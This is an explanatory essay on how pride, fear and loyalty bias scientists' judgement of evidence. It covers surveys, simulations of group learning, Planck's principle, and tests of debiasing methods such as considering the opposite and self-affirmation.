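Only about a quarter of these scientists, who had changed their minds and kept quiet, said that fear for their reputation was a reason. The most common reason, that they were not sure enough, is ambiguous. A scientist may be right to wait until she is sure, or she may be demanding more certainty to withdraw a claim than she needed to publish it.

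The survey could not count people whose pride had kept them from losing confidence. It also probably attracted scientists who already worried about errors, because the organisers advertised it on social media and mailing lists, including groups devoted to research methods.

### How researchers rate their own conduct

Pride also affects how researchers see their own skill and honesty. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) report on a survey to which Statistics Sweden, a government agency, invited every researcher at the country's state-funded universities. The 11,050 who took part (33%) read eight rules of good research practice, such as reporting methods openly and judging others' work fairly, and then compared themselves with other researchers in their field.

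About 44% said they followed the rules more than their peers did, 55% said about as much, and less than 1% said less. Researchers also favoured their own field, though less strongly. 29% thought it was better than others and 8% thought it was worse. Researchers in medicine rated themselves and their field most generously.

Lindkvist and colleagues interpret this as inflated self-belief, but they acknowledge an argument by the economists Benoît and Dubra that rational people can give such answers. Suppose that half the researchers in a field are careful and half are careless. In a given year, 40% of the careless ones discover a serious mistake of their own, and the careful ones make none. The 80% of the field who found no mistake should each put their chance of being careful at 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, so most of the field can reasonably think themselves better than average. In this example,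 however, the other 20% know that they are careless, whereas almost nobody in the Swedish survey rated themselves below their peers.

Some of those people may not have replied. Others may have known their faults but not wanted to admit them to a government agency, in which case their answers would not show what they believed. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* compares scientists' claims with published work. Among scientists who experiment on animals, 44% claimed that their latest paper reported assigning the animals to groups at random, whereas reviews of the literature find this in about 27% of papers. For calculating the sample size in advance, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. These gaps might be due to self-flattery, but unusually careful scientists may also have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire.

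Researchers also disagree about what good practice is. A newer survey by the Swedish team and two colleagues found that attitudes to questionable practices vary more between individuals in the same field than between fields (described in Linköping University, 2026). If each researcher judges everyone by her own standard and has chosen her habits to meet it, most will rate themselves above their colleagues even without flattering themselves.

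Researchers' good opinion of their own conduct could still affect how they weigh evidence. When a replication fails, a researcher who is sure she is more careful than most will find it natural to suspect the other laboratory. Neither survey tested whether researchers do this.

### Fear of colleagues

Fear of punishment seems mostly to affect what researchers say. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions they considered taboo, and chose ten for a survey. These included the claims that men and women have evolved different psychological characteristics, that bias is not the main reason few women work in science and engineering, and that demographic diversity often makes workplaces perform worse. In late 2021, 470 psychology professors rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were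 that each conclusion was true and how reluctant they would be to share their view in settings such as a conference.

For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50. For nine of the conclusions, professors who believed them tended to be more reluctant, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. For the tenth, that academia discriminates against Black people, professors who doubted it were more reluctant.

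Fear kept these professors from expressing certain beliefs, but they still held them. The survey cannot rule out that fear changed what other professors believed, because a professor who had talked herself out of an awkward belief would sincerely rate it as false and feel no reluctance to say so.

The professors were most afraid of attacks on social media, followed by ostracism and insulting labels. They worried much less about being fired. Tenured professors, who are protected from dismissal, reported the same amount of self-censorship as untenured professors, about 40 out of 100.

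The professors put their own risk of ostracism at 55 on average, but their support for ostracising someone who offered genetic or evolutionary explanations for race or sex differences averaged only 15. Clark and colleagues suggest that professors may overestimate how many of their peers endorse such punishments, or may be reacting to the few who do. Fearing those few could be rational. If only one colleague in twenty would start a campaign against someone, a department of 30 has about a 79% chance of containing at least one.

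Only about 10% of the invited professors took part, and the most fearful may have stayed away or skipped questions. Professors who reported reluctance on a sliding scale would not necessarily stay silent at a conference. Attitudes may also have changed since 2021.

Researchers who stay silent can give others false beliefs, even if everyone reasons well. Suppose that 40 of a field's 100 members believe a claim and 60 doubt it. If 30% of the believers and 80% of the doubters say what they think, a newcomer hears 12 people for the claim and 48 against. She will estimate that 20% of her colleagues believe it when 40% do. If she treats expert opinion as evidence, she will become too doubtful of the claim, even though she has no motive to doubt it.

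An earlier survey comes closer to showing that disliking a finding makes researchers less likely to believe it. Members of the Society of Experimental Social Psychology tended to disbelieve findings they considered undesirable. But as in the death penalty studies, the disbelief may have come first, since someone who thinks a finding false has more reason to regard its spread as harmful.

### Fear of doing harm

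Scientists may also suppress a finding to protect other people. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as trying to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor scientific quality. They argue that scientists often censor research themselves, to protect their own reputations, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. In a 1948 survey, 17% of male and 25% of female clinical and abnormal psychologists wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour censored, some because they feared it would corrupt the young.

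The paper's modern evidence includes a database of 486 American scholars whom others tried to punish between 2000 and June 2023 for their teaching or research. Other scholars targeted a colleague's research in 64 of these cases, nearly all of which involved concerns about harm. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation that employed at least one of the paper's authors, compiled the database. The database can't show how often scientists suppress findings privately. In a separate national survey, 34% of faculty said peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research.

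Pressure not to publish sometimes comes from colleagues who mean well. The economist Roland Fryer found no racial differences in who the police shoot. He says that colleagues took him aside and told him, "Don't publish this. You'll ruin your career." He published anyway. His colleagues may have doubted his evidence, but the reason they gave was the harm to his career.

Cases are harder to judge when people give scientific reasons for rejecting research but might be worried about harm. In one experiment, Stephen Ceci and colleagues sent university ethics boards proposals that differed only in which group's treatment they would examine. The boards were more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than one of discrimination against women or minorities. They justified the rejections with ordinary complaints, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently.

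The boards may have knowingly used the sample size as an excuse, or they may have sincerely found it more worrying in a study they disliked. The second would be motivated reasoning, and Clark and colleagues think that such reviewers are often unaware of what is influencing them. The letters of rejection would be the same in either case, so the experiment, like Mahoney's with referees, shows that the topic affected the judgement but does not show what the judges believed.

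Authors can make the opposite mistake. When a journal rejects a weak paper, its author has an obvious motive to believe that the editors censored it, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that some do. Its critics Darlow and Gray objected, among other things, to the very low response rate of a survey it cited of academics in New Zealand. In that survey, 53% of respondents said that they were not free to state controversial opinions. Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, accepted that this figure might be too high or too low. They also pointed out that nobody had data on the harms and benefits of censorship. Without such data, a scientist who withholds a finding to prevent harm is usually guessing about that harm.

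### Fear of seeming alarmist

Climate scientists have opponents who watch their work for exaggeration. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that this scrutiny and the scientific habit of restraint lead climate scientists to understate the dangers of warming. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

They compared past projections with what happened, mainly those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models simulated, and the oceans took up more heat than earlier calculations implied. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release,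 although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Temperatures rose roughly as expected. However, the IPCC's first report projected more warming and more sea level rise than occurred.

Brysse and colleagues call their explanation plausible and grant that other causes may contribute, such as climate processes that speed up in ways projections miss. The pattern is also weaker than a list of underestimates makes it look. If projections were equally likely to be too high or too low, five independent ones would all be too low about 3% of the time. But these five are not independent, because warmer oceans expand and raise the sea level. If they amount to only two independent projections, the chance that all are too low is 25%.

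The climate scientist Gavin (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called this evidence "weak tea". He thinks the failed predictions show that scientists prefer things they can calculate to things they can only describe. Melting ice sheets were hard to model, so projections tended to leave out their more dramatic behaviour. He adds that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions, including some who extended a curve in the 2010s to forecast that the Arctic would soon lose its sea ice. He and others criticised those forecasts for lacking a physical basis, not for being dramatic. He also finds little evidence that scientists play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful, but notes that the charge of reticence is hard to disprove because reticent scientists would not admit to it.

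Brysse and colleagues describe two processes without clearly separating them. Scientists who fear that contrarians will call them alarmist may soften what they write while privately expecting worse. Scientists who demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones may sincerely not accept the alarming ones yet because, like the sceptic in the telepathy example, they think a false alarm is worse than a missed discovery.

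A commenter named Stefan, replying to Gavin, suggested that people who have lived in a stable world find it hard to believe that it could become very different, and that those who speak out risk ridicule and public attacks. Reports that many authors must agree on may also include only what the most cautious author will accept. Comparing climate scientists' anonymous estimates with the reports they sign would help to separate these explanations. If the anonymous estimates were more alarming, fear or the need for agreement would be holding back what scientists publish. If the two matched, any bias would have to be in what the scientists believe.

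## The position that a community can correct its members' biases

Pride, loyalty and fear may bias many scientists without leading their field to wrong conclusions. Two proud rivals will each look hard for flaws in the other's work, and a reader who sees both sets of objections may learn more than she would from two researchers without strong views. Someone who takes this position can accept all the evidence that individuals are biased, because she only has to hold that a field can be more reliable than its average member.

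### How biased people might do good science

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In a passage that Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces, he wrote that objectivity comes from "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", not from individual scientists trying to be objective. If a scientist is certain that his theory is right, his competitors only take this as a challenge to prove him wrong. Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building a laboratory on his island and reaching the same results as we have. He argued that this would not be proper science, because Crusoe would have nobody else to correct his prejudices.

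Popper thought that some stubbornness was useful. In 1975 he wrote that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", since a theory never gets a proper test if its supporters drop it at the first bad result. The philosopher Miriam Solomon gives the example of continental drift, which survived long enough to be accepted partly because its supporters were stubborn.

Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), argued that selfish motives can also help by spreading researchers over several theories. Suppose ten chemists can each work on either of two rival theories, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with 30%. If a theory is right, n chemists working on it will prove it with probability n/(n + 2). If all ten choose the likelier theory, the field has a 58% chance of success. It would do best with six on the likelier theory and four on the other, which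 gives 73%.

The chemists can get close to this without caring about the field. Suppose each wants as much credit as possible, and those who prove a theory share the credit equally, so a crowded theory offers each chemist a smaller share. Once eight are working on the likelier theory and two on the other, nobody can gain by switching, and the field has a 71% chance of success. But nobody in this example believes anything false, because all ten can agree on the 70%. Kitcher's argument therefore defends ambition as a reason for choosing what to work on, but not as an influence on how to judge the results.

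The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend biased judgement more directly. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people evolved to reason in order to persuade others and to assess what others tell them. On this view, one-sidedness is a good way to divide the work of an argument, since each person finds the reasons for her own side and leaves her opponent to find the rest. People are lazy about their own arguments but demanding about other people's. In a 1998 experiment, about one in ten students solved Wason's card puzzle alone, compared with about three-quarters of small groups.

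The philosopher Uwe Peters uses research of this kind to argue that values which push a scientist towards a predetermined conclusion may make the group's work more reliable, even when they distort her own thinking.

Groups may do so well at the card puzzle because anyone can check the answer once somebody explains it. A failed replication is harder to agree about. Kahneman and Treisman were able and trusted each other, yet they argued for years without either changing their mind.

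Michael Strevens asks even less of individuals. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he argues that science works because of one rule, that scientists may argue in print only from empirical tests. In private they may believe a theory because it is beautiful, because it suits their religion or because a rival hates it. His examples include the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who badly wanted Einstein's theory of gravity to be true. During an eclipse in 1919, Eddington and his colleagues measured how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds, and Newton's about half that. Two telescopes gave roughly 2.0 and 1.6, but a third gave 0.9. The astronomers blamed the third telescope's optics and discounted its result, but they published the figure. Other scientists could therefore disagree with them, and later measurements supported Einstein.

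The rule helps much less when scientists leave out inconvenient figures. Chabris did this in his chess study, so his critics could not dispute those results.

### A simulation of stubborn researchers

Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, use a computer simulation to test whether stubbornness can help a group. Between 3 and 11 simulated researchers try to find out which of two options is better, for example treatment A, which succeeds 49.9% of the time, or treatment B, which succeeds 50% of the time. The difference is so small that someone who tried each treatment 1,000 times would see the worse one come out ahead about 47% of the time.

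Each researcher starts with random beliefs, as if she had seen a handful of trials. In every round she tests the treatment she thinks is better 1,000 times and tells everyone the result. She always learns from her own result, by adding the successes and failures to her running totals. She accepts each colleague's result only with probability

p = λᵗ

Here λ is the probability she would have given that exact result beforehand, and t is the strength of her bias. If t is 0, she accepts every result. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56% of the time when t is 0.25 and 32% of the time when t is 0.5.

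A group fails when a run of misleading results convinces everyone that A is better than B. Nobody then tests B, so nobody discovers the mistake. Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups at each setting and found that groups with a stronger bias settled on B more often. Researchers who preferred B and resisted evidence against it kept testing it, and their data eventually persuaded the others.

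The biased groups were more accurate but took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while some groups with the strongest bias (t = 0.75) still disagreed after 30,000. A group that needs a decent treatment soon might do better with less bias. Bias also makes little difference when the problem is easy. If A succeeds 47.5% of the time instead of 49.9%, nearly every group finds the right answer with or without bias.

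The formula makes researchers more closed-minded than the word "moderate", which Gabriel and O'Connor use, might suggest. A test has 1,001 possible results, so any exact result is improbable. The table shows how often a researcher would accept a colleague's result if she is confident that a treatment works half the time, or if she has no opinion and thinks every success rate equally likely:

| | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
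|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, and the result is the expected 500 successes | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Confident, and the result is a surprising 532 successes | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| No opinion, whatever the result | 18% | 3% | 0.6% |

At the middle setting, a confident researcher ignores 84% of the results that are exactly what she expected. The groups may do better mainly because their members ignore one another, not because they prefer agreeable evidence. Kevin Zollman had already found that simulated groups reach the right answer more often when fewer of their members communicate. Gabriel and O'Connor cite a 2024 paper in which Paul Smaldino and colleagues argue that anything that keeps a group's opinions varied for longer, including mistrust between groups, tends to help in the same way.

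The formula also makes a researcher doubt results that are surprisingly good for her favourite treatment, which few motivated reasoners would do. Gabriel and O'Connor had dealt with this in their original 2024 study by running another version of the simulation, in which researchers considered only which treatment a result favoured and whether they already thought that treatment better. Bias helped in that version too.

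The bias became harmful when researchers rejected surprising results every time instead of most of the time. Gabriel and O'Connor made them discard any result they considered less probable than a cut-off. Some supporters of A then became so confident that they rejected every result in favour of B, and the groups split permanently into two camps. A very low cut-off did little harm and sometimes helped slightly, but higher ones left fewer researchers with the right belief. The sceptic who dismisses every positive trial and stays at 20% reasons like these researchers.

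Even the milder bias may not help outside the simulation, which assumes that researchers report every result honestly and that successes are always unambiguous. Fernandes (2022), in *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, modelled people who exchange opinions while watching a series of ambiguous public signals. In the long run they never learned the truth, even if they interpreted the ambiguous signals impartially.

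Wanting to agree with colleagues can also stop evidence from spreading. In the simulations in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a member of a close-knit group may learn from an outsider that another option is better than the one her group uses. She keeps using the group's option because her colleagues do, so she never produces the data that would change their minds. In the abstract of a talk at the LSE, Zollman reports that biased communities can do better than unbiased ones but are "very fragile", and that small changes in who talks to whom can turn an excellent community into an abysmal one.

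Some members may therefore need to be more open-minded than others. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* suggests that editors, judges and moderators can limit the effects of bias on both sides of a dispute if they are open-minded themselves. A field can also keep studying several theories without relying on stubborn researchers. Jingyi Wu and O'Connor point out that funding bodies could pay for work on more than one theory.

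### Biases that everyone shares

The simulated researchers start with random preferences, so about as many favour B as A. Real researchers may all want the same answer, which is the main objection to relying on a community to correct its members.

Suppose that 50 researchers estimate the size of an effect, and that each one's motives push her estimate up or down. If these biases are independent, average out to zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of the 50 estimates will typically be wrong by 0.2/√50, or about 0.03. Now suppose that all 50 also share a wish that raises every estimate by 0.1. The typical error of the mean is then

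√(shared bias² + standard deviation² / number of researchers)

which is √(0.01 + 0.0008), or about 0.104. With 5,000 researchers, the part due to independent biases would shrink to 0.003, but the mean would still be too high by 0.1.

This can happen even when researchers' wishes are not identical. If the biases of any two of the 50 have a correlation of only 0.25, the typical error is again about 0.10, the same as for four independent researchers, and adding more researchers reduces it very little.

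Biases can be correlated because most people in a field have the same politics, had the same teachers or prefer positive results. Sharing opinions can add to the problem. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, people estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland, and some saw what others had answered. The estimates of those who did moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group was no more accurate, so an outsider who relied on how many people agreed would have mistaken their agreement for strong evidence.

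Shared bias also weakens the criticism that Popper relied on, because there may be no one with a motive to look for flaws in a welcome study. Suppose a journal sends each paper to three referees chosen at random. If half the field would dislike the conclusion, there is an 88% chance that at least one referee has a motive to attack it. If only a tenth would, the chance is 27%. This difference might matter a great deal, because Mahoney's referees noticed the mistake in his manuscript far more often when the results were unwelcome. Referees without that motive can find mistakes too, but on that evidence they are less likely to.

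### Planck's remark and the death of stars

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that knows the new idea, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, science does correct its errors, but only as fast as one generation replaces another.

Researchers who compared how quickly older and younger scientists accepted revolutionary theories found little support for Planck's claim. But such theories are rare and often too successful to ignore. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied ordinary biomedical research instead. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 small fields where these stars had worked with similar fields whose stars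 had lived.

After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Five years after the death, the extra papers from these other scientists had made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

The newcomers' work was also unusually influential. The number of their papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not clearly change. They worked on the field's main questions but drew on newer research, and much of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star. The newcomers were mostly outsiders rather than the star's old competitors.

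Stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award National Institutes of Health grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, outsiders' output after a star's death rose by about 13% in the fields of the more highly cited stars and by about 4% in the others. In the fields of the more eminent stars, it also seemed to rise less if the star's surviving collaborators sat on grant panels or wrote many editorials, but those differences were mostly uncertain.

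The study fits Planck's remark only in part. Azoulay and colleagues recorded what people published, so they cannot show that any star was wrong or judged evidence unfairly. The newcomers did not generally overturn what the field believed. They also did not publish more in total, because they wrote fewer papers in the fields they came from. Azoulay and colleagues add that a star who keeps others out may help a young field by giving it common methods, and they decline to say whether the change was good for science overall. But the position that a community corrects its members assumes that somebody will come forward to disagree, and the study suggests that some people with useful ideas stay away while a star is alive.

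Behavioural priming is a more encouraging case. Kahneman says its leading researchers "never conceded", but he considers the field effectively dead because everyone knows that a graduate student should not bet a career on it. He borrows the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between theories in trouble that improve in response to bad results and those that decline as their supporters make excuses. Eventually everyone except perhaps the theorist can see which is happening. The field changed direction within about a decade, without the older generation having to die first, because younger people could choose other work. But it helped that priming experiments are cheap and take a few weeks, so many laboratories could try them.

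### Fields without prompt feedback

A community needs results that can show its members to be wrong, and so does an individual who wants to develop good judgement. Kahneman distrusted intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein admired the intuitions of firefighters and other experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on when to trust an expert's hunch. The expert must work in an environment with stable regularities and have practised there for a long time, with quick and unambiguous feedback.

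Fire commanders and nurses in intensive care units for newborns often meet these conditions. Some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not meet the conditions. An expert's confidence is not good evidence of skill, since people can feel equally sure without any. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants they would use in various studies. The methodologists relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules.

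Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts may have skill at one part of their job and none at another, which is probably true of scientists. The psychologist refereeing the failed replication has seen many botched experiments and may recognise one quickly. Her sense that her own effect is real has been tested much less, especially if she blames her procedure whenever the effect fails to appear.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Similarly, if a referee rejects papers that contradict her theory, the published literature will seem to confirm it.

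Researchers who study whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe get very little feedback on that question. In 2022 Joe Carlsmith put the risk at about 5%, later raising it to about 10%, while Nate Soares put it above 90%. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for disaster to occur, and Soares listed things that must all go right to avoid it. If each of six steps has a 60% chance, the chance of all six is about 5%, so a list like Carlsmith's makes disaster look unlikely and a list like Soares's makes it look almost certain.

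People in this field have motives both to overestimate and to underestimate the risk from AI. They may hope for a bright future, or have careers that depend on AI going well. They may also enjoy seeing themselves as farsighted, or as brave enough to face a grim prospect, and their friends may favour either optimism or pessimism. Experiments on existing AI systems give them quick feedback on narrower questions, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the results still takes judgement. If they also adopt one another's estimates, agreement among ten people may be little more evidence than one person's estimate.

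## Attempts to make individuals less biased

Adding more researchers to a field does little about a bias they share, so it would help if each of them were less biased. Methods for reducing individual bias rest on different guesses about why people judge evidence unfairly. People may not think of the other side's case, may not care enough about being right, may find that the evidence threatens their self-image, or may not know they are biased. When a method fails a good test, the guess behind it becomes less likely. Almost all the tests used students or members of the public, so applying the results to researchers usually takes some guesswork.

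### Considering the opposite

Asking people to be fair seems to achieve little. Taber and Lodge told their students to be even-handed, but the knowledgeable ones still took most of their arguments from their own side. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement*, compared such requests with a more specific instruction. In one of their experiments, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read conflicting studies of deterrence, as in the 1979 experiment. The experimenters asked some students to be as objective as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

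Students asked to consider the opposite possibility showed less bias than students asked only to be fair. The same happened in another experiment, in which students tested an impression of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also reduced bias. The students were probably not just trying to please the experimenters, because a request to be fair makes the experimenters' wishes clearer, yet it worked less well.

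Lord and colleagues thought the bias came from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. That can happen to someone with no stake in the answer, so the method's success does not show that a wish caused the bias. In the worked example, the believer thought a positive study 77% likely to be sound and would have thought a negative one 56% likely. If she asked herself the question from the experiment, she would notice the difference and might go back to 70%, her rating from the methods alone. The question could therefore stop her from counting her prior twice, even if no wish had influenced her rating.

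The two experiments had only 150 participants between them. A later test, *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), was less encouraging. A journal accepted its plan before the researchers had any results. Without any intervention, participants preferred to read material that agreed with them and judged it more favourably. Neither considering the opposite nor learning about bias clearly reduced either tendency. An appeal to social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of, made participants less selective in what they read but did not significantly change how they judged it.

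Considering the opposite can help professionals with a different kind of error. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. Such a suggestion usually pulls people's estimates towards it, but the pull was weaker when the experts listed reasons why the price might be wrong. The task was close to their ordinary work, as reviewing a paper is for a referee. But they had no obvious reason to want the suggested price to be right, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the technique works when people want a particular answer.

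Another approach assumes that people know how to judge a study but do not think to do it. In three experiments published in 2019, participants read a news-style article about a study that supported or contradicted their views on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Some solved scientific reasoning problems before they read the article and judged the evidence, and others solved them afterwards. Solving the problems first reduced bias only when the experimenters also told participants to apply those skills to the article.

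This is less likely to help referees, because they assess methods for a living and the journal has already asked them to do so. The results still swayed how Mahoney's referees rated a paper's methods.

### Paying people to be accurate

Paying people to be accurate should help if they judge evidence unfairly because they gain little from being right, but *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* found that a bonus for correct answers did not remove the partisan pattern in what people believed. The researchers chose 20 politically charged findings from academic journals that most people would not know. They summarised each in a tweet-length message and altered half of the messages to contradict the real finding. They asked 350 Americans who did small online tasks for pay to share the messages they believed and discard the rest. Half the participants received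 a flat $1.50. The others could also earn 10 cents for each correct answer, so a perfect score would have more than doubled their pay.

Payment worked better with news headlines. In the first experiment in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, 462 American adults judged whether 16 headlines were accurate, half of which seemed more believable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Offering people up to a dollar for correct answers made them more accurate and less partisan. Across four experiments with 3,364 participants, payment cut partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. When participants were instead paid to identify headlines their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

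The two results are compatible if payment helps people only with things they partly know or can work out. Participants may have seen some of the headlines before, or recognised the websites they came from. Someone who has never heard of a research finding has to guess from what she already believes, and a bonus gives her no new information. Paying her can rule out carelessness or an answer she knows to be wrong, but it cannot show whether her guess comes from a wish or from a reasonable prior. Some of the bias about headlines probably did come from carelessness or knowingly wrong answers.

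A referee assessing a new result is more like the people judging unfamiliar findings. No editor can pay her for the right answer, because nobody knows it when she writes her report. She also has far more to gain from being right than a few dollars, so her bias probably doesn't come from caring too little about accuracy.

### Having to justify a judgement

Tetlock's mock trial suggested that people judge evidence more fairly if they know beforehand that they will have to justify their verdict. Later work showed that this depends on the audience. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* reports an experiment in which people who expected to explain themselves drifted towards the audience's view if they knew it and had not committed themselves. If they didn't know the audience's view, they reasoned more flexibly and looked for objections in advance. People who had already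 taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect but whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A chapter on intelligence analysis published by the National Academies calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before anyone relies on it. Tetlock also found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, so thinking harder does not always improve judgement.

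Scientists often do not meet Tetlock's conditions. The psychologist with a dozen successful experiments has already published her position, so having to justify her review in public would probably make her defend that position at greater length. A referee who knows what the editor thinks may move towards the editor's view. Accountability might do more for a specialist who has never written on the question, provided she learns before opening the manuscript that she will have to explain her verdict to people whose views she does not know. But the accountability experiments did not test referees.

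### Protecting self-image

According to self-affirmation theory, people resist some evidence because it threatens their sense of being good and capable. Researchers try to reduce this resistance by strengthening that sense in another area of life, usually by asking participants to write about a value that matters to them and describe a time when they lived up to it. A coffee drinker who has just done this should find it easier to accept a report that coffee is bad for her.

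Several early studies found that self-affirmation reduced political bias, but many were small, and the effect often appeared only under certain conditions, which differed between studies. One study compared self-affirmation with writing about a failure to live up to an important value. It had no neutral comparison group, so the difference could have arisen because writing about failure made people more defensive.

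In 2018 one researcher began collecting others' unpublished tests of self-affirmation. Eight teams eventually pooled 11 experiments, the largest with thousands of participants. The experiments measured outcomes such as belief in conspiracy theories, false beliefs that favour one party, and dislike of the other party. In theory, self-affirmation should mainly help people who feel threatened, such as strong partisans, so the teams compared its effect on them with its effect on everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference averaged 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006.

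The teams did not repeat the earlier studies exactly and did not vary how threatened people felt, so self-affirmation may work under conditions they did not test. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, still calls it promising. The review reports small benefits for health behaviour and cites work in which people who had affirmed themselves were more willing to abandon false beliefs, even those tied to their identity.

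These failures may have occurred because a short writing exercise is too weak, or because people do not reject evidence mainly to protect their feelings. Filip Kiil of Copenhagen Business School tested whether people reject contrary facts to relieve discomfort. If they do, the way they usually manage their emotions should affect how biased they are. According to PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts*, avoiding bad feelings does not explain the bias.

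Hutmacher and colleagues nevertheless think that the importance of a belief to a person's identity best predicts how strongly they will defend it. They suggest that connecting a conclusion with values the person already holds may help. A conservative might accept climate policies more readily as a way to protect God's creation than as a limit on capitalist growth.

Someone could try this on the psychologist by telling her that the failed replication shows the limits of her effect, not that the effect is false. She might then take the data more seriously, but if the effect does not exist, she would be misinterpreting them.

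### Why people don't see their own bias

Many scientists know about motivated reasoning and assume that it mostly affects others. In *The bias blind spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people think they are less biased than other people. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the experiments with students in Hong Kong and online participants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of eight biases, including the tendency to judge new evidence by whether it fits one's views. They then rated how much they and other people showed each, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly):

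| | Own bias | Other people's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 45 students in Hong Kong | 5.60 | 6.35 |
| 303 Americans | 4.64 | 5.78 |
| 621 Americans in a later survey | 4.69 | 6.48 |

The average gap was about one standard deviation, but it was only about a third as large for shortcomings such as procrastination, which people notice more easily in themselves.

The researchers also asked participants to compare themselves with the average person on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. They then explained that most people rate themselves too favourably, and asked whether an objective measure would agree with their ratings. Only 18% of the Americans admitted that they might have flattered themselves, as did 21% of a group of Hong Kong students taking a social psychology class. Some of the others may really have been better than average, but the Americans' average rating on the desirable traits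 was 6.43, where 5 meant average, so many of them were probably wrong.

Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, argues that wanting to look good is only part of the explanation. People judge other people's bias by what they do, but judge their own by looking inward for a bad motive. Bias is mostly unconscious, so they find none. The psychologist would remember checking the replication's sample size and its instructions to participants, but would not remember wanting the paper to be wrong. Looking inward more carefully would only reassure her. Yet forensic clinicians rated introspection among the best remedies for bias, according to Palo Alto University's *What Works and What Doesn’t*.

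Disagreement makes the blind spot worse. According to Pronin, people assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who has the same facts and disagrees must be biased. When American students considered responses to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, they thought fellow students were more biased the further those students' views were from their own. Scientists who disagree can do the same, as Borjas and Breznau did when they suggested that their critics' motives had influenced the critics' work.

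Telling people about a bias mostly helps them see it in others. In one experiment, participants took what they thought was a test of social intelligence. Those told they had done well thought the test was more valid than did those told they had done badly. Even after the experimenters explained how this bias works, participants were more willing to admit that a fellow participant might have shown it than that they had themselves. This may explain why the psychologists in McDiarmid's study who said they knew more about motivated reasoning updated their beliefs no better than the others.

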